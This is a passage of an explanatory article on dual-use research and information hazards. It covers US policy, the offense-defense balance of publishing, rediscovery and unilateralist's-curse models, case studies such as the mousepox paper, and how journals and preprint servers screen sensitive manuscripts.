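# Handling the publication of dual-use research: refusal, private requests to authors and restricted release

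## What is dual-use research, and what can be done before it is published?

Dual-use research is research done for legitimate purposes whose results someone could also use to cause harm. If a paper describes a weakness in an encryption scheme, the people who rely on the scheme can learn about it, but so can anyone who wants to read their messages. Research on how a virus spreads can help public health officials or, in principle, an attacker. Most such work is published in full without objection. Occasionally an editor, an official or a colleague tries to hold some of it back, usually shortly before publication.

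During the Cold War, American officials used "dual-use" to describe work with both civilian and military uses, especially nuclear physics, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The term had little to do with biology until 2001. Early that year a group in Australia reported an engineered mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and in the autumn someone mailed anthrax to members of Congress and the media. The Australians had been working on pest control and had not expected the result. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, uses their case to show how hard it is to spot dual-use research in advance.

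Almost any result in the life sciences could count as dual-use, so the label alone does not show which research is worrying. In 2007 a US government advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), therefore defined a narrower class, dual-use research of concern (DURC). It covers life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, animals, the environment or materiel. The word "directly" narrows the class most. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, checked its projects in 2012, it found 785 that used a pathogen or toxin on the official list and classed ten of them as DURC, according to the Congressional Research Service.

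### Three ways for information to be hazardous

Outside biology, the more general term is information hazard. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He divided these hazards into many types, and *Types of information hazards*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his definitions. An apartment building with a keypad on the front door illustrates the three types that matter for publication.

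A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the four-digit code for a door. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details, such as the remark that the most worn buttons on a keypad show which digits are in the code. The remark doesn't include the code, but anyone who hears it can go and check the keypad. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already available. Suppose a tenant penciled the code beside the door years ago and nobody cared, but then a neighbor complains about it on the town's web forum and strangers start to come by.

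The three hazards call for different treatment. Cutting a table or methods section from a paper can deal with a data hazard but does little about an idea hazard, because the title and abstract usually reveal the idea. When the danger is attention, a public dispute over whether to publish the paper may do more harm than the paper itself would have.

### The options, from mildest to most severe

| Option | What happens | Who can impose it | At what stage |
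|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everything appears, including data and methods | Authors and outlet; this is the default | On acceptance, or when authors post a preprint |
| Added context | The paper appears whole, with text on its benefits, its safeguards or the reasons for printing it | Authors or editors; officials can suggest it | Peer review and revision |
| Delay | Someone holds the paper until a fix, a review or a meeting has taken place | Authors, employer or editors; a funder through grant terms; officials can ask | Any time before release |
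| Redaction | The findings appear with specific details removed | Authors or employer; editors as a condition of acceptance; funders and officials mostly by request | Usually peer review, though it works best before any talk or preprint |
| Restricted release | The findings are open, and only approved users get the sensitive data, code or methods | Whoever holds the details, if someone will run the access system | At publication, and for years afterward |
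| Refusal by the outlet | A journal, conference or preprint server turns the paper away | The outlet alone | Screening or peer review |
| No publication | The results stay with the people who produced them | Authors; an employer by contract; a funder by terms agreed in advance | Any time from the design of the project |
| Legal secrecy | Disclosure becomes an offense | Government, for limited kinds of information | Usually before or during the work; for inventions, at the patent application |

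A preprint server is an online repository, such as arXiv or bioRxiv, that posts papers after brief screening and before peer review.

These options are listed in order of severity, which is a poor guide to their effect. Redaction can keep details out of print more effectively than a journal's refusal, even though refusal sounds harsher. Rejected authors can submit the full text to another journal the next day, while authors who agree to a redaction remove the details from every version they control. Reversibility also matters, because authors can end a delay or restore a redacted passage whenever they like, but nobody can recall a published paper.

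The milder options have all been used. In 2005 the NSABB approved a paper on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus but suggested that its authors say more about the benefits to public health. *Science* published it with an editorial but without the suggested changes. The same year the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* delayed a mathematical model of an attack on the milk supply after a letter from a federal health official. The journal's publishers met with the government, then printed the article as they had first accepted it, with a commentary. In 2013 researchers at California's health department withheld genetic information about a new strain of the botulism bacterium because they knew of no antidote to its toxin. According to the National Academies, later work showed that existing antitoxins could block the toxin.

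Funders have more leverage than anyone in the table except the authors, because they can write conditions into a grant before the work begins. Under a 2012 US policy, an agency that judged a project to be DURC could agree with the researcher on where, when and how fully to report the results, and could request voluntary redactions if that was not enough. In June 2017, however, the White House science office told the National Academies committee that no agency had reported using voluntary redaction for a project under that policy.

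### Why so much rests on the last step

By the time a manuscript reaches an editor, much of its content has already been shared. In a 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a National Academies committee noted that results spread through informal contacts, preliminary presentations at meetings and consultations with colleagues. Funders may also have received progress reports. The committee concluded that oversight should begin when researchers plan the work, but it also wanted a review at publication, because publication spreads results most widely, "including to those who would misuse them."

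A second reason is that early review misses things, because reviewers of a grant proposal are guessing at results that do not exist yet. The mousepox result surprised the researchers who produced it. NIH funded two teams working on bird flu viruses that could pass between mammals, but according to the Congressional Research Service, it did not know the results were dual-use until the teams submitted their manuscripts to journals in 2011. A finished manuscript is often the first complete account that anyone outside the project reads, and the editor who reads it can refuse to publish it.

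The National Academies committee called it "not ideal" to wait until a paper is ready for publication to decide whether to restrict it. By then, authors have spent years on the work and their careers depend on publishing it, so the committee saw a strong disincentive to restrict anything. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the committee that neither editors nor reviewers have the training to recognize DURC. He wanted funding agencies to identify risky projects at the start.

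Publication is no longer a single event. Participants at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) said that computational biologists also release their work through preprints, code repositories, sites that host AI models, conference talks, blogs and social media. By the time a journal editor sees a paper, its author may already have released the work in several of these ways.

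### The institutions and the current rules

US policy on open research goes back to a worry that Soviet scientists were gaining militarily from American universities. A National Academies committee under Dale Corson studied the problem in 1982 and found that for most university research, the benefits of openness outweighed the near-term military loss. It also described a small "gray area" between open and classified work, where restrictions lighter than classification might make sense. This area covered technology that was developing fast, had direct or dual military use, was close to application, would help an adversary soon, and was held only by the United States or its friends. The report did not explicitly consider biology.

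The Reagan administration declined to regulate the gray area. Its National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in 1985, leaves federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories unrestricted as far as possible and uses classification where national security requires control. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive, including after the attacks of September 2001. Imperiale and David Relman of Stanford argued to the National Academies committee that some life-science research does fall in Corson's gray area and may need restriction short of classification. Other participants replied that officials would do better to identify and counter what is dangerous than to keep it secret, especially now that other countries fund and publish similar work.

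Biology got its own institutions after the anthrax letters. Editors of major journals issued a joint statement on security in 2003. The 2004 report, also called the Fink report after its chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink, identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved review and favored self-governance by scientists over regulation. The government set up the NSABB in 2005 on the report's recommendation. The board can only advise. Between 2005 and 2012 agencies sent it six manuscripts, and journals eventually published all six, some after revision. The government then removed the board's power to review specific experiments in the April 2012 charter. The board may have up to 25 voting members, but NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page names five and lists no meeting after November 2024. The charter on that page dates from April 2024 and runs for two years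 unless the government renews it.

The rules for researchers have changed more often. The 2012 policy covered seven types of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and a 2014 policy added duties for universities. In May 2024 the government brought DURC and "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential," which are pathogens modified to be more likely to cause a pandemic, under a single policy. Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 called for a new one. At the 2025 workshop, co-chair Alex John London already described the 2024 policy as rescinded, although the government did not formally replace it until more than a year after the order.

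The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026. It drops DURC as a category. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research," meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. The definition of those consequences expressly includes information hazards. A single independent review body handles doubtful cases. Purely computational work is exempt from the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. Agencies have to write the detailed guidance. The policy gives them 120 days in one place and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

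The policy's provisions on publication are mild. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potentially dangerous work, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. If a journal wants authors to flag such work in their cover letters, the authors must describe their precautions. Under the firmest provision, universities and other institutions with federal life-science funding are to avoid releasing information that compromises national security. The policy sets out no procedure for identifying such information. Institutions can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding for a violation, so some may read the provision broadly.

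### What the government cannot do

Most of these rules depend on federal funding. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service estimated that the federal government funded about 53% of basic research in the United States and 39% of applied research. The Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the 2025 executive order called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had left out. For now, the 2026 policy only encourages institutions with no federal funds to follow equivalent procedures, and leaves further measures to a working group. Abroad, US rules bind only those who take US money, and no international body has a mandate to oversee DURC.

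The US health department has no authority over journal publishers. During the bird flu dispute, Francis Collins, then director of NIH, told the NSABB on legal advice that it had no power to redact manuscripts. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, had written in 2005 that officials deserve a hearing but "can't order the nonpublication of a paper" because they find it sensitive.

Under the First Amendment, American courts presume that a government order forbidding publication in advance, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. KPBS (2017) reported the 2017 committee's finding that free-speech protections limit what officials can do even about results that might help a bioterrorist. The government can classify information only if it owns or controls it, or if someone produced it for the government. Congress has made two exceptions, for information related to nuclear weapons and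 for patent applications whose disclosure might harm national security. Neither classification nor these exceptions cover the work of a privately funded biologist who is not seeking a patent.

Export controls, which restrict what Americans may send or tell to foreigners, reach somewhat further, but they give researchers a reason to avoid security review. The rules exempt fundamental research, which is work that scientists ordinarily publish and share. If a funder insists on a security review before publication, the work loses that exemption, and the researcher may need a license to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same laboratory. Passages that authors cut from a paper can also fall under the controls. The Commerce Department's controls no longer apply if the researcher posts everything online and no classification or grant condition forbids it. Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin,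 two lawyers who advised the National Academies committee, warned that stricter export rules might lead researchers to avoid security review and publish their work to free it from the controls.

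## When does withholding a result reduce the danger?

Withholding a result reduces the danger if attackers would gain more from it than defenders would, and if nobody else is likely to find it soon. But some of the people who never see the result might have used it to build a defense.

### Who gains more from a paper

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing a piece of research makes its misuse more or less likely. They took the term "offense-defense balance" from international relations, where it means how easy it is to attack compared with defending, and applied it to knowledge. They deliberately left out the general benefits of open science, so a paper could still deserve publication even if publishing it made misuse more likely.

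Attackers gain less from a paper if they would have found the result themselves or heard it from other attackers. They also gain less if they would not read the paper, could not understand it, or lack the skill or equipment to use it. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to apply the result but could not have found it.

Different parts of a paper help different people. The central idea matters most to skilled attackers who could not quite have reached it themselves. Code matters more to less skilled attackers, since a skilled one can often write it after reading the paper. In AI research, a finished model is most useful to people who can't afford to train one. Publishing a paper without its code therefore mainly stops less skilled attackers.

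Publication helps defenders only if they did not already know about the problem, a fix is possible, someone works on it, and people adopt it. Adoption can be the slowest part. A company can change its website in one place, but a better lock works only where building owners have installed it.

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) applied similar reasoning to biology, with particular attention to the kind of attacker. If the likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, sharing an easily discovered hazard adds little danger, because those groups probably know it or soon will. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them might never reach even an easy insight on their own. Nonlinear, an organization that published a reading guide to information hazards, gives the example of poisoned Tylenol capsules. Anyone could have tampered with the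 capsules for years, but the poisonings multiplied only after publicity.

### Why software is a special case

People who find software flaws usually publish them, often after giving the maker time to prepare a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe think this makes sense for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Secrecy also achieves less for software flaws than for new scientific results, because there is a constant supply of flaws and they are easier to find.

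The computer scientist Steven Bellovin added another reason in a blog post, *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011). He wrote that too many companies respond to a reported flaw by denying it, questioning the finder's competence or calling in lawyers. Many flaws get fixed only because someone has published them or threatened to.

Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only simple remedy he saw was to give up master keys, and owners would have had to change their locks building by building. In biology, some viruses, including HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, so a paper that helps someone make a dangerous virus may be of little use to defenders. The imbalance is even greater in nuclear engineering, because the blueprint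 of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone protect against a nuclear attack.

AI misuse often exploits a social habit. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Recognizing people by voice is useful, and a software patch can't stop people from doing it. Software that detects fake speech might help, but it could require monitoring calls and could mistake real people for fakes. Attackers can also train their systems to evade detectors. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research increases misuse in "a significant fraction of cases," and more often than publishing software flaws does. They based this conclusion on general features of the two fields and did not count cases.

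Several AI researchers had already argued the opposite in 2019, after OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a program that generates text. A University of Washington team, including Rowan Zellers, released the code for Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that others could study the threat and build defenses. Richard Socher of Salesforce first said that such models weren't dangerous. When his team released one, he accepted that there were dangers but said that researchers needed access to guard against them. Aaron Gokaslan and a fellow master's student at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

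Shevlane and Dafoe replied that withholding a model may still reduce the danger even if one capable actor can copy it. Some governments could build such a model, but many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power, and reproducing an idea is easier than having it first. The Grover team's own results also show that detection has limits. After the team's detector filtered out the fake articles it could recognize, the remaining ones were harder to catch unless the detector was trained on many of them.

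An outbreak can start without an attacker, and Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors." Withholding the mutations that make bird flu more contagious could hinder someone who wants to start a pandemic, but it also makes a natural outbreak harder to spot, because health officials don't know what to look for in wild birds. The comparison with software therefore doesn't settle whether withholding results reduces the danger for biology as a whole, and the answer can differ from one pathogen to the next.

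### How long does the secret have to last?

Even if a result would help attackers more than defenders, withholding it reduces the danger only until somebody else finds it. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters.

Suppose a laboratory discovers a new way to cause harm, and no defense exists yet. If it publishes the result, many people work on a defense and finish it in 2 years, but the public is unprotected until then. If it shares the result only with a small approved group, the defense takes 4 years, but the public is safe in the meantime unless another group finds the result and makes it public.

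The time until rediscovery, X, follows an exponential distribution with an average of T years, which means the chance of rediscovery is the same in every month until it happens. If X is less than 4, the public is unprotected for 4 - X years. Otherwise, it is protected throughout. Over the 4 years, the secret lasts for T(1 - exp(-4/T)) years on average, so the expected time without protection is 4 - T(1 - exp(-4/T)) years.

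| Average time to rediscovery (T) | Expected years unprotected if published | Expected years unprotected if withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | about 3.0 |
| 3 years | 2 | about 1.8 |
| 10 years | 2 | about 0.7 |

The two policies are equal when T is about 2.5 years. Below that, the laboratory does better to publish.

The model leaves out a good deal, and its result depends on the assumption that the defenders keep working at the slow pace even after the rediscovery is public. If everyone instead joins in at that point and the remaining work goes twice as fast, all the figures in the last column halve, to about 1.5, 0.9 and 0.35 years, and withholding is better in every row.

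That correction fails if whoever rediscovers the result keeps quiet. A May 2026 message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), an email discussion among open-source software maintainers, notes that maintainers who keep a flaw secret get a duplicate report if a second well-meaning person finds it, but if an attacker finds it, the attacks start while the maintainers are still keeping it secret. Still, one quiet attacker may do less damage than everyone who could have read the paper, and the two are equal in a model that only measures years.

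A withheld result can also leak. Suppose rediscovery would take 10 years on average, but a leak from the approved group would take 3. The result then stays secret for only about 2.3 years on average, and the expected time without protection rises from 0.7 years to about 2.1, slightly longer than if the result had been published. A larger approved group may find a defense sooner but has more people who could leak the result, so a laboratory that can choose the group has to weigh speed against the risk of a leak.

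Finally, the model assumes that a defense will arrive. If none is possible, publishing the result leaves the public permanently unprotected, and withholding it delays this by T years on average.

### How soon do others find the same thing?

Most real estimates of T come from software. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* reports a 2017 study which found that someone else had rediscovered 12.87% of flaws in Google's Chrome browser within 60 days. If that rate stayed constant, T would be about 1.2 years. Across all the software in the study, the rediscovery rate rose over eight years to 19.6% in 2016.

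The rate of rediscovery probably isn't constant, though. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for three years. Then a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it independently within a few days of each other, according to *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017). A long period without rediscovery is therefore weak evidence that a secret will last.

AI tools have since shortened the interval between independent discoveries of some flaws. Greg KH (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that Linux kernel maintainers were getting reports of the same flaw from different groups within a few days, before they could finish the fix. Another participant argued that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026) estimated that Samba, a file-sharing program, receives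 more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security flaws. He added that language models make it easier to work out an attack from a published patch, which is a reason to keep coordinating fixes so that all users install the patch at about the same time.

None of this shows how soon a second laboratory would repeat a biology experiment, which takes staff, materials and months of work. Authors deciding whether to withhold a biological result have to guess T.

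Writers also disagree about whose rediscovery should count. Researchers often say that withholding is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Nonlinear's guide includes this as a legitimate factor under the name "counterfactual rarity," meaning how few other people have the information or will soon get it. Shevlane and Dafoe would count an attacker's own discovery but not another scientist's publication. They want researchers to ask what the whole field should do, because if everyone publishes on the grounds that someone else will, nobody holds back. This is a good reason for a field to agree on a rule, but it is less help to a scientist who knows that a rival's paper comes out next month and cannot stop it.

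### The unilateralist's curse

When several groups have the same result, it may still come out even if all of them are careful. Suppose five groups have a result that would do more harm than good if released. Each group decides independently, with a 10% chance of wrongly choosing to release it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. With ten groups, the chance of release rises to 65%.

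Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of N groups has a probability p of releasing by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 1 - (1 - p)^N. No group in their model is selfish, and each is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

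The 41% figure depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. In practice they may read the same risk assessment or consult the same expert. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of release would stay at 10%, so for real groups with similar information it is probably between 10% and 41%.

Bostrom and colleagues offer the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible historical case. In 1939 he realized that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

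Their remedy, a "principle of conformity," is for people who could act alone to become more reluctant to do so, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They can start by talking to each other, but if the result itself is the hazard, discussion spreads it. Someone who can't consult the others can assume their own estimate is the most optimistic in the group and discount it. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but with four possible actors, each should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation of the estimation error above zero.

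People can also defer to a law, a custom, or a real or imagined majority vote while continuing to disagree. In the five-group example, a vote would go wrong only if at least three groups made the same mistake, and the chance of that is under 1%.

Deference can also keep a beneficial result from being published, because the optimist is sometimes right. Suppose a result would do a great deal of good, but each of the five groups has only a 40% chance of recognizing this. If any of them can publish alone, the chance of publication is 92%. If a majority must agree, it falls to 32%. Giving every group a veto creates the reverse of the original problem. If five reviewers can each block a safe paper, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block it 41% of the time.

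Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the papers and followed the result, he would presumably have kept them secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, goes further, arguing that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the loss of funding or promotion, and that another rule in favor of deference would slow progress generally. Its author accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but adds that its harms are well known and that well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem.

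Bostrom and colleagues suspect that people remember successful mavericks better than those who did harm. They also think that scientists may face less pressure to conform than in the past, since science rewards originality. Another reason to defer when deciding whether to publish is that a group can reverse a decision to withhold a result but not a decision to publish it. Deferring therefore does less harm when a result can wait than when people need it at once, as with a warning about an outbreak.

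### What holding back has cost

Bellovin found that attackers could break into computers by abusing the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses. After talking with various people, he decided not to publish his paper on the attack. He gave it to trusted colleagues, who probably passed it on, and to CERT, an organization that handles computer security problems. According to Linux Journal, he wrote the paper in 1990 and released it in 1995.

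He published because attackers had started to use the method. He never learned how they got it. Someone may have shared the paper carelessly, or an attacker may have stolen it or rediscovered the idea. In 2011 he concluded that the delay had mainly hindered the development of countermeasures, and that he was "wrong to have held back the paper."

People rarely withhold a paper, watch what happens and then report that withholding it was a mistake, and Bellovin had no obvious reason to be hard on himself. Still, nobody can know how many attackers would have used the method if he had published in 1990. The private warnings also had some effect. The abstract of the published paper, *Using the Domain Name System for System Break-ins* (Bellovin, 1995), mentions a defense that Berkeley built in response to reports of the problem, but adds that the possible defenses had limits.

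The losses from restricting research are harder to trace in biology. At the 2025 National Academies workshop, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, one of Lewis's coauthors, said that scientists knew too little about the H5N1 bird flu virus, then spreading among birds, cows and other animals, because "it's been so hard to do research in this area." This is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement, and it concerns barriers to doing the research at all, which can prevent scientists from learning far more than cutting a few details from a finished paper would. Lewis and colleagues describe a case closer to publication, in which the California researchers withheld the genetic sequence of their botulism toxin and so also severely limited the number of groups that could work on an antidote.

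### Mousepox, and how hard it is to see a hazard coming

All of these calculations assume that somebody has recognized the hazard. The engineered mousepox virus of 2001 shows how easily people can miss one, even when they have thought about it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* reports that the research agency's biosafety committee and a government committee on genetic manipulation both reviewed the Australian project before it began. The researchers had told both committees that the virus might kill the mice, though the researchers thought this unlikely because earlier test mice had been genetically resistant to mousepox. Ron Jackson, one of the researchers, recalled that neither committee raised any issue beyond routine containment.

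The researchers had imagined a deadly virus, but the reviews did not consider what this might mean for smallpox, a related virus that kills about 30% of the people it infects. The reviewers' job was to assess the experiment's risks to people and the environment. Lewis and colleagues think this is typical. Biosecurity rules mostly deal with dangerous materials, even though information is increasingly the larger worry.

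Scientists disagreed afterward about whether the result should have been foreseen. Another group at the same institution argued that it was predictable and that the experiment should never have gone ahead. The group wrote this after the result was known, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the argument. Lewis and colleagues also mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and possibly dangerous virus, threw it away and published nothing. If the stories are true, the published cases undercount such results.

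Before publishing, Jackson and his colleague Ian Ramshaw consulted other scientists, including the smallpox experts Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the result. The head of their agency asked the Australian government, which did not object. The government reasoned in part that another group might make the same change to a contagious virus without realizing how dangerous it could be. Critics replied that a way to make smallpox worse could only endanger society. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs.

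Lewis and colleagues don't say whether the paper should have been published, but they say that a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilization, so publishing for the sake of "raising the alarm" needs a stronger justification than it would for a less dangerous agent. They advise researchers to ask how much a result would add to what is already available. If an attacker would need several pieces of information, the most hazardous one is usually the hardest to discover. When researchers can't tell how dangerous a result is, Lewis and colleagues recommend caution, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it.

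By that test, it is unclear how much secrecy could have achieved in 2001. The *Journal of Virology*, which printed the paper, had published similar research in 1996 and 1998, and Jackson counted four earlier papers on closely related viruses. Refusing the paper would have withheld the most alarming result, but the work that led up to it was already public.

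## Can journals and preprint servers stop a dangerous paper by refusing it?

A journal or preprint server can refuse a paper, but the authors can still send it elsewhere. Editors seldom find out how much a refusal achieves, because they refuse very few papers on security grounds. When a manuscript worries them, they usually ask the authors to say more about safety precautions and then publish the paper.

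### What editors agreed in 2003

On February 15, 2003, 32 journal editors released a joint statement on papers that could help someone make biological weapons. Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* reports that Ron Atlas, president of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), urged all other journals to follow the statement, saying, "It can't be done by one country alone."

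*Dual dual-use research of concern*, a later article, summarizes the editors' position. Papers must contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work, because science depends on independent checks. Journals should set up ways to review worrying manuscripts. If a paper's potential harm outweighs its potential benefit to society, the editor should consider changing or refusing it. The editors also asked scientists to be careful about what they share in seminars and on websites, which journals don't control.

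The demand for repeatable experiments limits what an editor can change. In January 2011 the NSABB held a roundtable with editors from *Science*, *Nature*, *Cell* and other journals. According to NSABB slides (2011), they agreed that methods sections should stay detailed enough for others to reproduce the experiments. An editor who follows this rule can publish a commentary with the paper but can't remove the details most useful to an attacker. If those details are the problem, the editor has little choice but to refuse the paper.

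### From submission to decision

Authors get the first chance to raise a concern. ASM asks authors to declare possible dual-use problems in their cover letters. Its 16 journals include the *Journal of Virology*, which published the mousepox paper. Under the current *Dual Use Research of Concern* policy of Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, authors should disclose whether their study falls under any existing regulations and name the authority that approved it. In 2010, *Nature* left the matter to its editors and did not ask authors or reviewers to identify dual-use work, according to a survey of journal policies by the NSABB (2010). A declaration helps only if the authors recognize the problem, and in the mousepox case even the official reviewers missed it.

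The journal then makes its own check. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works at ASM. Software searches each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of pathogens and toxins on an official US list. People also assess the manuscript against a set of questions. If either check raises a concern, the editor in chief looks at the paper and can pass it to a committee that includes current and former members of the NSABB.

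*Science* has a different procedure, which it revised after the bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012. Greene, Brink and colleagues (2023) found in *The Biorisk Management Casebook* that its editors judge a paper's scientific merit before they consider security. The editors consult outside experts when necessary and try to reach a consensus, whereas the ASM committee votes.

Judging merit first saves editors from doing a security review of a paper they would reject anyway. But they can then reject a manuscript with weak science and a dangerous method before anyone has considered the danger. In its 2010 survey, the NSABB found no journal with a policy for papers that raised security concerns but failed on merit. The authors are quite likely to submit such a paper to another journal, perhaps one with no security check.

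The deeper review is usually an informal discussion among a few people. Greene and colleagues studied eight organizations that manage biological risks, including ASM and *Science*, and none had a standard form for this stage or a common unit for measuring risk. The organizations assessed a project's risks and looked for ways to reduce them, but none routinely and explicitly weighed the risks against the benefits. This is surprising for the two publishers because, under the 2003 statement, editors should compare harm with benefit. Springer Nature's policy contains the same test.

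The quality of the discussion also depends on whom the editors know. ASM has staff who once took part in the NSABB's work. Most organizations that use outside reviewers find them through personal and professional contacts, and the reviewers are usually volunteers. Several people told Greene and colleagues they felt lucky to have such experts and doubted that others could find them.

Journals and their editors have almost always published worrying virus research in full, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*. They usually asked for more detail about safety and security measures, and often added an editorial on the scientific value of the work. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, an article on laboratory risks, mentions several exceptions in which an editor persuaded authors to redact or modify details.

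The editors at the 2011 roundtable warned that commentary, such as an editorial, might draw attention to a paper that would otherwise "fly under the radar." Springer Nature reserves the right to correct, retract or remove an article after publication, but readers may have saved copies by then.

### How often do journals refuse a paper?

ASM has never refused or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, according to Gordon and colleagues, though it has published some alongside editorials. Springer Nature expects the risks of an otherwise acceptable paper to outweigh the benefits "only very rarely."

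Surveys of other journals have found similar results. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and his colleagues contacted a random sample of 400 life-science journals and got 155 replies. *One Study, Two Paths*, a news feature, reports that of the 155, only 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts and nine (5.8%) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years.

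Both percentages are uncertain. More than 60% of the journals didn't reply, and those with a policy may have been more likely to do so, which would make the true share with a policy lower. The share that had reviewed a dual-use paper may be too low, because editors may not recognize such papers. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term. Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

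In a later survey of 127 chief editors in 27 countries, none had ever refused a submission on biosecurity grounds. About three-quarters agreed that editors have a responsibility to consider these risks, but only 11 had any experience with a biosecurity review. The absence of refusals is therefore weaker evidence than a sample of 127 would suggest. If one in five editors with such experience had refused a paper, a sample of 11 would still contain no refusals about 9% of the time.

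At least one journal has refused papers over dual-use concerns. After ASM editors cited the survey of 127 editors in a 2015 editorial, Stuart Nightingale, a consultant to NIH, replied with a counterexample in a letter, *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*. He recalled an editor telling an international meeting in 2008 that her journal had rejected two manuscripts because it could not resolve its concerns. One author had refused to make the changes she wanted, and another outlet then published that paper.

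The numbers may be low because dangerous papers are rare or because editors are missing them. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a blog post about a review by Gene Godbold and colleagues, supports the first explanation. About 20,000 papers use the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract, but Godbold's team found only 15 that described experiments meeting the federal criteria for dangerous gain of function research. If fewer than one paper in a thousand is dangerous even in this group, an ordinary biology journal could go many years without receiving one.

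According to the same post, most dangerous research does not use the phrase "gain of function", which is a reason to take the second explanation seriously. A journal that searched for the phrase would get thousands of harmless papers and still miss most of the dangerous ones. This is presumably why ASM combines its keyword search with human judgment.

Journals publish too little about their reviews to answer the question. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* calls the available figures fragmentary and criticizes Resnik and his colleagues for urging more journals to adopt policies without first finding out what existing reviews had achieved. Resnik has since argued in the journal *Health Security* that journals should be open about how they review dual-use research of concern. If they published how many papers they flagged, changed and refused each year, outsiders could at least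 see whether the reviews ever make a difference.

### What preprint servers check

Authors use preprint servers because they are fast. At bioRxiv, the main server for biology, staff and volunteer scientists look over each submission, usually within a few days. Its sister server for medicine, medRxiv, tends to take somewhat longer, since a false claim about a treatment can hurt patients. At arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, volunteer moderators check above all that a submission is scholarly and in the right category.

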